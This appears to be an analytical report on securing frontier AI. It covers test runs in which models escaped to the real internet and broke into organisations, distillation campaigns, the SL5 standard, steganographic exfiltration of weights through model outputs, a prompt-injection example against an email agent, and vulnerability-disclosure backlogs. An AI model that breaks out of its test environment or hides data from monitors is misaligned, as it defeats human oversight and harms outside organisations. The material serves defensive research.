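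| State what the model may and may not do, as instructions and not as claims about its surroundings | Models that believed they were offline took real companies for props | Evaluation designer |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds | Incidents from April went unnoticed until July | Detection engineer |

Supervised trial runs can reveal common failures, but catching rare ones requires live monitoring. In the British tests, about 8 per cent of runs went wrong, so a trial of 20 runs would have had a more than 80 per cent chance of revealing the problem. In Anthropic's review, the rate was about one in 23,500, so even a trial of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4 per cent chance. The real rate for the faulty environment was probably higher, since many of the runs Anthropic checked were of other tests.

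When a test needs internet access to be realistic, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside the test's limits. It has also promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors. The practices are commitments that Anthropic has asked for, and their value depends on whether anyone checks that they are followed, particularly when a developer wants results quickly before a launch.

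The failure at Irregular would have been the easiest to prevent. An infrastructure engineer at either company could have tried to open an outside web page from a test machine before the first run. Each company may have assumed that the other had checked. The evaluator's engineer doesn't work for the developer, but controls the environment where an unreleased model runs with its safeguards off, and probably has more influence over what that model can reach than most of the developer's own employees. The same is true at the British institute, where one engineer's work affects tests of several developers' models.

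Security staff much further from frontier development mattered too. Claude got into the three organisations with basic techniques, so ordinary good practice there might have kept it out. The registry's automatic checks limited the damage from the malicious package, although the people who built them had probably never considered that a frontier model might write such a package.

It is harder to estimate how much another engineer would add at an evaluator. Checking for an open connection would have been very valuable in March 2026. That check is now on Anthropic's list, so somebody will probably do it regardless of who is hired. A new hire adds most by finding mistakes that are not on the list.

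### Copying through customer accounts

Anyone with an account can buy a model's answers, so distillation requires no break-in. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so companies there use resellers that hide who the real user is and open accounts with false identities or stolen payment details.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say in their September advisory that distillation is the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and they think the Chinese government is probably aware of it. They say the copying goes back to at least late 2024 and that its targets include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

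Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, covers seven Chinese companies, five of which are also on the agencies' list. The two accounts are probably not independent, since Anthropic shares information with the authorities. It gives figures for five of the companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
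| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not every exchange became training data. Moonshot, for instance, forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude, passed off the answers as its own model's, and saved at least some of them for training. One of those customers, whom Anthropic believes to be connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a particular person, apparently without knowing that the data would go to an American company.

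### How fraud specialists respond

Much of the defence resembles the work of fraud teams at banks and online shops. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fake accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. This rate would not be unusual for a business that uses Claude in an automated program, so an analyst who looks at one account at a time may see nothing wrong. Better evidence comes from what thousands of accounts have in common, such as disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections through the same resellers.

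Banning accounts one by one has little effect. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, so that it can act against all the accounts together. The American agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate. They also want developers, cloud companies and resellers to share information, because the copiers spread their requests across several providers to avoid notice.

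It is hard to ban fake accounts without also banning honest customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a million new accounts, of which 5,000 are fake, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest accounts. It will flag 4,500 fake accounts and 9,950 honest ones, so banning every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers. This is one reason to ask suspicious customers to prove their identity first, as Anthropic does, and to ban only those who fail.

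Even a very good fraud team lets many exchanges through. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if roughly 10,000 transcripts make another model noticeably better at coding, hacking or biology. If Anthropic had blocked 99 per cent of Alibaba's exchanges, about 1.5 million would still have got through. Machine-learning engineers therefore try to make each answer less useful as training material. Claude shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and a small model shortens some of what Claude writes between steps of a task. Anthropic tested these measures by training other models on protected transcripts. The measures clearly reduced the benefit to the copier for coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic says the measures are "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

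These measures also have a drawback for honest users, who see less of how the model reached its answer. The agencies' suggestion that developers subtly alter answers to suspected copiers seems riskier still, because a detector could wrongly flag a hospital, which would then get worse answers and might never find out.

No single job would have prevented the copying, and most of the useful ones do not involve the weights. Fraud analysts and threat investigators at the developer can see all its direct customers. Cloud companies and resellers also sell access, and some resellers remove the information that would identify the user, so a fraud analyst at one of these companies may be able to spot a copier whom the developer cannot. Copiers also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. A security engineer at a retailer, for example, can remove one way in by keeping the company's keys safe,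 although this would have little effect on a reseller with thousands of fake accounts.

### What a copy is worth, and the pull towards theft

Unlike a thief with the weights, a company that distils a model has to train its own on the answers. This requires computers, engineers and a reasonably good model to start from, and the result usually falls short of the original. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April memorandum that copiers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models but can sell similar ones at a lower price, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Kratsios also argued that the copies' abilities may not last as developers get better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

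However, distillation is easier to repeat than theft, because a copier can start again with every new release without breaking into a secure network. A copy made from Claude also lacks Claude's safeguards, and it may be more dangerous than its training data suggests. Anthropic found in its own research that distilling a frontier model can help another model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

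Anthropic argues that blocked copiers may turn to theft. The clearest evidence so far for this is a milder kind of displacement, in which a blocked copier switched to other models. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time, and gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then moved to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Copiers will probably try the next-easiest account before they try theft. As with theft, extra protection may therefore be worth most at the least protected developer.

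The argument would be stronger if every developer closed the easy routes. Most of these companies may be unable to steal weights themselves. But if the Chinese government knows about the copying, as the agencies think likely, it also knows what its companies would lose without it, and its intelligence services could try to steal the weights.

Whether better defences against copying are worth having depends on how much more harm a theft of the weights would do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that copying does one unit of harm a year and that better defences halve it, but also lead more attackers to try to steal the weights, raising the yearly chance of a successful theft from 2 to 3 per cent. The defences are then worth having unless a theft would do more than 50 times as much harm as a year of copying. It probably would not if other developers will match the model within months. If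 the model can do much of its developer's research, a theft might do that much harm, and the developer should strengthen the protection of its weights before it makes copying much harder.

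## Designing stronger protection from outside: the Security Level 5 standard

In August 2026 Anthropic conceded that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop a state that attacks with new chains of zero-days. Much of the work on protections that might stop such an attack happens outside the developers, at think tanks, universities and non-profit groups. Researchers there can spend years on problems that a developer's own staff keep postponing, and several developers can use the results.

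### The task force and its draft

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, designs protection at Security Level 5, RAND's highest security level. It had about 40 members in May 2025. By March 2026, its technical group alone had 100, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators.

The task force wants developers to be able to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to, which it calls "optionality", but does not ask them to adopt it today. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the group's non-profit host, the Institute for Security and Technology, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5 on the current path. The group designs its protections mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, when a model may be worth more to the developer as a researcher than as a product.

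Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the group's first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The web edition, updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families and aims at 2028 or 2029. The draft is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. Many of the catalogue's entries leave details for the organisation to fill in. For example, one requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation choose the actions. The overlay specifies operations on protected models and their encryption keys, and adds that one of the two people must belong to the most thoroughly vetted staff. An organisation that already follows the catalogue can therefore see at once what is new. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for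 AI* also recommends starting from NIST's catalogue.

The draft begins with facilities, hardware and workforce because these take longest to change. A developer cannot add a security feature to a finished chip or easily rebuild a data centre's walls. This first version therefore leaves out most of what SL5 requires, including most controls from the US government's existing rules for highly sensitive systems. A developer could meet all 43 of the draft's controls and still be well short of SL5. Ten of them mainly refer readers to NIST's guidance on supply chains.

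The draft describes a private network with no outside connections, on which staff and AI models do research. "Weight enclaves" within the network hold the weights and the machines that use them directly. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, while experiments written by AI run on confined machines elsewhere in the network. All the equipment sits in "Red Zones", rooms built to many of the rules American intelligence agencies follow for handling secrets. They have interlocking doors, no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. The company's own security chief certifies the rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether this gives as much assurance as government accreditation.

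### Three controls in detail

**Limiting what leaves an enclave.** NIST's control on exfiltration requires organisations to prevent it and to test their defences at intervals they choose. The overlay adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. An intruder with an administrator's login may be able to raise a software limit, but a hardware limit still holds, even if nobody notices the attempt. To stay below the limit, a developer can remove a model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. The developer can also have the protected model send out only a plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside carries out.

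The draft does not specify a limit, but a rough calculation shows what one might allow. For the theft of a four-terabyte model to take two years, a developer could let out at most about 5.5 gigabytes a day, or half a megabit per second. At four bytes per token, that is about 1.4 billion tokens a day, which may be plenty for a research staff but would not be enough for a popular product. At its peak, Alibaba's copying campaign alone drew nearly 3 million exchanges a day from Claude. At 1,000 tokens each, the answers would have needed about twice the daily allowance. The control therefore suits a model that a developer keeps for its own research, which is the draft's main intended use.

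It also makes training harder, because each enclave must be in a single facility and any transfer above the limit must travel on encrypted drives. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes a conflicting trend in which companies such as Microsoft now link distant data centres to train a model together. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rule, and speculate that sites could exchange their updates once a day on physical drives.

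**Vetting staff.** Under NIST's catalogue, organisations must rate the risk of every position and screen people before giving them access. The overlay sets five levels of sensitivity, from ordinary staff to custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company checks it against sources that a private employer can legally use. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the employees and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only custodians may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present.

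Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough to protect against a leading state. They say companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict monitoring, and the draft does not settle how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard. In a talk called *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that an extremely high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, that some may be impossible to replace, and that government clearances take too long. A developer that copied the government's rules could lose many of its best researchers. This control therefore needs background investigators and employment lawyers as well as engineers.

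**Buying chips and racks.** NIST requires purchase contracts to state the buyer's security needs, and the overlay lists what to demand of AI chips. A chip can only compute with unencrypted weights, so encrypting them elsewhere does not protect them from someone who can attack the chip. The chip must be able to prove its identity, prevent the computer it is plugged into from reading its memory, encrypt its traffic with other chips, reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering. Today's chips do only part of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor for some of the protection, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

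Racks that hold the weights must also block electromagnetic emissions, because a nearby spy could extract information from them. The draft requires a reduction of 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion, but it leaves open whether that much is necessary.

A common list of requirements is especially useful here because a chipmaker is more likely to add a feature that all its biggest customers want than one that a single developer requests. The person with the most direct influence over this control may be an engineer at the chipmaker rather than someone at a developer or on the task force.

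The draft is less convincing on sabotage through training data. It requires developers to hold outside data in a separate area until software has screened it and people have reviewed suspicious items. Developers can build that area now, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detectors cannot reliably catch sophisticated attackers, so an adequate detector does not yet exist.

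### Checking a model's answers for hidden weights

A public service has to send out far more text than a strict hardware limit would allow. A thief who controls the server that generates this text could hide the weights in it, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting this.

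A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server uses a random number to choose one. Suppose the next token could be "red" (50 per cent), "blue" (30 per cent) or "green" (20 per cent). One common method divides the range from 0 to 1 in these proportions, so numbers up to 0.5 give "red", those from 0.5 to 0.8 give "blue" and higher ones give "green". A random number of 0.62 produces "blue".

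A compromised server can pick the word that encodes the next piece of the weights instead of using the random number. All three words are plausible, so a filter that looks for strange text won't flag any of them. Even if the thief keeps each word's usual frequency, each choice can carry about 1.5 bits on average.

To prevent this, Rinberg and colleagues make the random numbers reproducible. The server generates them from a seed, a starting value that always gives the same sequence. A separate, trusted server later runs the same model on the same prompt and answer, and checks whether the seed should have produced each token. If the number was 0.62 and the answer contains "green", something is wrong. The thief must not be able to choose the seeds, because that choice could carry information. Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than writing it, because the checker already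 has the whole answer and can process its tokens together.

The match is not always exact, because computers round numbers in slightly different ways. If the random number is 0.4999, one machine might choose "red" and another "blue", even though neither has been tampered with. The checker has to tolerate these near-ties, so they are the main place left where a careful thief could hide data. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much results vary without tampering and calculated how much information a thief could hide within that variation.

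They tested the method on four openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic could carry stolen data undetected, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, it would take only about 50 days.

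The rate of false alarms is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1 per cent and its list of contributions gives it as 0.01 per cent. A million checks could produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second, which a security team could investigate much more easily.

The method has other limits:

- It covers only the model's answers, so a thief can still use another network connection or carry out a drive.
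- It cannot catch a model that someone has trained to reveal its own weights, because the checker runs the same model and expects the same answer.
- The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, which the developer must also protect.
- Frontier models are larger than those in the tests and run on more complicated systems, so the slowdown might be smaller for them.

The method could make a hardware limit much more effective. If an enclave lets out 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte takes 100 days. If the enclave sent out only checked text, and a thief could use only 0.5 per cent of it to carry stolen data, the theft would take about 55 years. The real gain would be smaller, because a research enclave also sends out measurements and other data that the checker cannot reproduce.

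Developers have a commercial reason to use this method because it also detects faulty servers. One of its inventors, Keri Warr, works at Anthropic, which has since built a prototype with a related purpose. The task force also thanks Warr in its draft. Outside research often has ties to the developers, which probably makes adoption easier.

### What experts would do first

The standard and the output check are two of many possible projects. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 study by researchers at RAND and Irregular (the evaluator involved in Anthropic's test incidents), ranked a wider range. The researchers invited 30 experts to initial interviews, spoke to five, and then listed 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added ideas and scored each project's importance, and the researchers averaged the scores.

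Seven other experts then estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers looked up how much work was already under way. The cost-effectiveness score rises with importance and falls with effort and existing activity. Effort includes organisational difficulty as well as money. The table shows the top five of each ranking.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
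| 1 | A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI | A public collection of trusted security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing, which protects data inside the chip during use | A framework for managing the risks of AI agents |
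| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how AI might attack the systems it runs on |

Only information sharing and the framework for AI agents appear in both top tens, which together contain 18 different projects. Confidential computing and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights (eighth) made the top ten for importance but not for cost-effectiveness. Technical standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness but missed the top ten for importance. The experts apparently thought better hardware was very important but hard to achieve, while writing standards was less important but comparatively easy. The exact order deserves little weight because only 14 people scored the projects, and one or two different participants could have changed it.

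By their descriptions, at least five of the 18 projects need a government or several companies at once: deterrence, information sharing, joint public and private investment, government background checks and coordinated incident response. One organisation could write two more, technical standards and a shared vocabulary, but they do little until others use them. The two projects rated most important are among these seven, so even an excellent security team at one developer cannot carry them out alone.

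Some of the study's authors could profit from its recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments, and two of those three co-founded it and own shares. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The study ranks specifications for red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness and methods for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and several other recommendations concern such monitoring.

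The study discloses all this. RAND recruited reviewers with no financial stake, gave them the disclosure, and asked whether the method favoured the interested authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The workshop's guests scored importance, which also limits the authors' influence. But the authors wrote the initial list and chose whom to invite, and the reviewers could not know how a different group would have voted. RAND also employed several of the authors, so its review was less independent than one by an unrelated organisation would have been.

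### From research to adoption

Outside research can reach AI developers quickly but may change little about their security. RAND published its security levels in 2024, and within two years both Google DeepMind and Anthropic were using them in their safety policies. Yet the December 2026 reviews still put Anthropic and OpenAI at or below SL3. A common scale is still useful, because it let those reviews state their findings in a way that outsiders understood.

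The next step is to turn the levels into requirements that an auditor can check. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *Securing AI Data Center*, NIST's page for an online workshop in July 2026. The agenda included Thiergart's presentation on the SL5 overlay and others on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and the task force's rules for secure rooms and emissions (NIST, 2026).

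A place on the workshop's agenda does not mean the standard has been adopted. Four days after the workshop, NIST opened its own draft on AI data centres for public comment. In it, Guo and Tomlinson note that these sites lack established standards, but they cite neither RAND's report nor the SL5 standard. They probably wrote most of the draft before the workshop. They also cover only the computing environment and leave buildings, supply chains and personnel to separate work. The SL5 draft has more to offer on those subjects. Even NIST's final guidance would be voluntary for private companies.

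Outside work protects nothing until a developer adopts it, which is its main weakness. The SL5 draft has some promising support. It acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and Google DeepMind's former CISO, but states that this does not imply endorsement. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have publicly committed to meeting the standard.

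Aiming for optionality does not solve this problem. A developer can activate SL5 within six months only if it already has suitable buildings, chips and vetted staff. It would have to pay for them years in advance, while its competitors spent the same money on better models. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart suggested that governments could reward stronger security with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. Thiergart also encouraged people who can join a developer's security team to do so, because those teams must eventually put the protections in place, and advised outside groups to build what the developers' security leads say they need.

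This advice is sensible, but a security lead under commercial pressure may ask for tools that fit current operations and avoid requesting anything that would slow research. An independent group can publish an unwelcome requirement without risking its members' jobs.

The standard may also come too late. It targets 2028 or 2029, while Anthropic thinks its models could automate much of AI research as soon as early 2027. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) offers a narrower design that might be ready sooner. The design protects only finished models in use and relies on strict separation between systems and on data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. RAND says that developers and governments could build such centres now with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it considered SL5 as a whole out of reach. Fixed software, limited connections and restricted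 physical access make the design unsuitable for most purposes. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

### A proposed national effort

If developers will not pay for SL5, a government could. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Sella Nevo proposed a national programme lasting two to three years. Nevo also led RAND's 2024 report and is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, so the three works are not independent of one another.

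Nevo's case for public money begins with developers' weak incentive to prevent harm to others. For example, if a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model to use in a future war, the developer's profits do not suffer in peacetime.

Under the proposal, the White House would coordinate work on software, hardware, personnel, facilities and security operations. The National Security Agency (NSA) would help developers audit their code, and other agencies would fund tamper-resistant hardware and design screening for staff. The screening might require changes to employment law, for which there is a precedent in the nuclear industry. Four times a year, government hackers would test the most important AI systems with attacks that commercial testers cannot fully imitate, using real zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' logins.

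For data centres, the government would start with a feasibility study and then build small pilot sites that run models but do not pretrain them. It would own the full-scale sites and operate them with private partners, much as it does with its national laboratories. Nevo expects these sites to cost tens of billions of dollars.

The programme would develop protections without requiring anyone to use them, and Nevo says it would not in itself slow AI development. That makes the proposal easier to accept but postpones the hardest decision. A government would still have to persuade, pay or compel developers to move their best models into these sites, which would give the government much more control over those models.

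The government may be needed more for its intelligence agencies than for its money. Anthropic might be able to finance a secure site itself after its stock-market listing, but it cannot buy classified intelligence about who is trying to recruit its staff, or hire the NSA to attack its network. Only government employees can do this work, and some of them could do more to protect frontier models than most employees of the companies that build them.

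## Work far from the frontier: AI customers and common software

Protecting frontier weights better does not help a hospital whose attackers use a model anyone can download. Such models may already be fairly good at finding software flaws. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that the security firm AISLE used small open models to detect several flaws Anthropic had showcased when it announced Mythos Preview in April. AISLE made the task much easier by showing the models the pieces of code that contained the flaws. But one security executive told Nolan that Anthropic's staff expected hacking skills like Mythos's to become widely available in six to 18 months, between October 2026 and October 2027.

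Guarding model weights can delay the spread of hacking abilities but probably can't prevent it, because other developers will train comparable models. The delay is useful only if people at hospitals, banks, utilities and software projects use it to repair their systems, which is the strongest argument for working far from frontier development.

### Companies that use AI

A company that connects an AI agent to its email, files or payment systems has to limit what the agent may do, protect the data it can reach and check the code it writes.

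An agent is most dangerous when it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages outside the company. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told the US Congress that one safeguard for riskier uses is to make sure no single agent has all three. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose an agent answers a company's email and can look up customer records. A criminal sends it a message with hidden instructions to collect the records and mail them to an outside address. If the agent follows the instructions, the criminal gets the records without breaking into anything. A security engineer could prevent this by letting the agent draft replies but not send them, or reduce the damage by letting it see only the record of the customer who wrote, though either limit makes the agent less convenient.

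Setting these limits is ordinary security engineering. Nobody can reliably predict whether a model will follow a malicious instruction, but a firewall blocks a forbidden connection whatever the model does. Protecting connected data is also familiar work. A company can cut off a breached supplier, as Notion did with Fireworks AI, only if someone has kept track of the company's connections.

Code review may need more expertise. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests but left the underlying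 mistake in place. The flaws were unusually hard and newer models may do better, so the result is weak evidence about routine code. But it shows why a company shouldn't treat passing tests as proof that a repair works.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how fast an AI attacker can work. OpenAI's models took more than 17,000 actions against the company over a weekend, according to The Irish Times (2026), or roughly one every ten seconds. Hugging Face is not a typical AI customer, but an ordinary company could face an attack at the same speed, and no analyst can read alarms that quickly. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman therefore recommends controls such as network isolation, hardened systems and safe patching; isolation in particular works even when no staff are awake to respond.

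### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that defenders could use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic gave the model to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain.

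One serious flaw was in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts connections. Mythos Preview wrote a program that exploited the flaw to forge certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Anthropic says an attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked legitimate. The flaw has since been patched.

How much of this required a new model is disputed. In its review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. For exploitation, it combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

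The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations had 142 per cent more serious flaws on record in April than the 2025 average, and 262 per cent more in May. But Glasswing also brought a lot of new money, so older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in this work are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

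Meserole told Congress that the latest models' hacking skills were on trend, not a sudden jump. The testimony relied mostly on software engineering scores and the number of flaws models had found, so it conflicts less with Epoch AI's finding about exploitation than it first appears.

### The repair backlog

Finding flaws is now much easier than fixing them. The table compares Anthropic's open-source figures from May, quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with those Anthropic (2026) published in November.

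| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these five months, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

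Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower count of repairs from the security firm VulnCheck, with 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released patch.

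The apparent trend also depends on which figure is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. But Anthropic's total of patched flaws has risen by 208 since September, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported it as 421. Repairs are slow but have not stopped. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix quietly in their own products. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone.

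Anthropic's 37,966 findings are only candidates, although critics often compare the number of fixes with that total. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 94 per cent as real. That rate does not cover the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers without this check. Anthropic sends some reports unreviewed because its capacity for human review is limited. Maintainers can opt in to receive unreviewed reports directly through its OSS Scanner service.

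Results vary widely between projects. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. By contrast, pancake, who maintains the program-analysis tool radare2, received 372 reports in one email and spotted no false positives (*Myths in R2Land*, 2026). But pancake works on it almost alone and as a hobby, and at an hour per flaw, the batch would take more than nine full working weeks. Mozilla shipped 271 fixes in one version of Firefox, but more than 100 developers had worked on them for about two months.

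Money alone does not remove this bottleneck. In August, Anthropic announced another $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, according to SecurityWeek. Credits pay for running a model, which may help sort reports and draft patches, but someone who knows the code still has to decide whether a patch is safe. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the scanner as a service for projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws, so it won't help the most overloaded projects much either.

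The backlog gives attackers another reason to break into Anthropic. The company and its partners know of many genuine flaws that they have not yet reported, and of thousands more that have no patch. Anthropic publishes only coded fingerprints of these flaws, but a thief who got the underlying reports would have many ways into other people's systems. Each flaw that an outside maintainer fixes makes the reports less useful to steal.

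### The 2026 surge and the open letter

Glasswing accounts for a small part of a much larger increase in reported software flaws. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries (CVEs) for 2026 in the public catalogue of these flaws (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*), compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 in another count. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI, but only about 0.5 per cent of the 2026 entries credit Anthropic.

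The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent. An engineer who fixed 100 flaws at random would fix one or two that attackers use, so choosing the right flaws matters more than fixing many. Official severity ratings are an unreliable guide to which flaws to fix. In Garrity's comparison, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent of the same flaws that highly. A company's security staff can choose better by checking which of its machines run the software, whether outsiders can reach them and whether attackers are already using the flaw elsewhere.

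A steady share of a growing total still means more attacks. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's analysts had counted 141 exploited flaws by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google and VulnCheck count differently, so their figures shouldn't be combined. Google attributes the rise more to attackers exploiting known flaws faster than to a surge in new zero-days. Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to work out what was fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. AI makes this comparison quicker. A maintainer's fix can therefore increase the danger for customers who are slow to install it, and someone at each of those customers has to install it promptly without breaking anything.

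These attacks were part of the background to OpenAI's August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. In it, more than 100 organisations urged every company to treat security like an incident that comes before everything except critical business. Anthropic had done something similar in April, when it moved product engineers to security. The signatories also asked governments to fund defence at essential services, and AI developers to provide money, models and hands-on help. The number of supporters later passed 150, according to TechInformed.

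The letter is weak evidence that help is coming. Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, notes that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. Some of them also sell the defences they recommend. Still, the threat to essential services is real. Sabin mentions an attack on American water systems that used a script apparently written by AI. Small utilities were once partly protected because hackers needed a lot of time to understand their equipment.

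### When proximity is a poor guide

Unlike weight security, broad defence still helps after a model's weights are stolen. A server patched against a particular attack resists it whether the attacker is using a stolen frontier model, a distilled copy or no AI at all. But patches limit only the harm from hacking. They do not stop a thief from using the model to design a biological weapon or speed up a rival's research, so they cannot replace protection of the weights.

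The main argument against broad defence is that many people already do it. Most of the world's five million security workers protect ordinary organisations, and each usually protects only one. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million at a bank in Project Glasswing. That sum matters a great deal to the customer, but it is tiny compared with the harm a stolen frontier model could cause. Also, if a large bank's best applicant turns it down, the bank will probably hire someone nearly as good.

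A small water company may be unable to find or afford a security specialist. Meserole warns that automation could make such poorly defended places worth attacking, when skilled hackers previously had better uses for their time. A specialist who works there may be almost impossible to replace, but would protect only one town. Someone who secures the control equipment that hundreds of water companies buy could be just as hard to replace and protect far more people.

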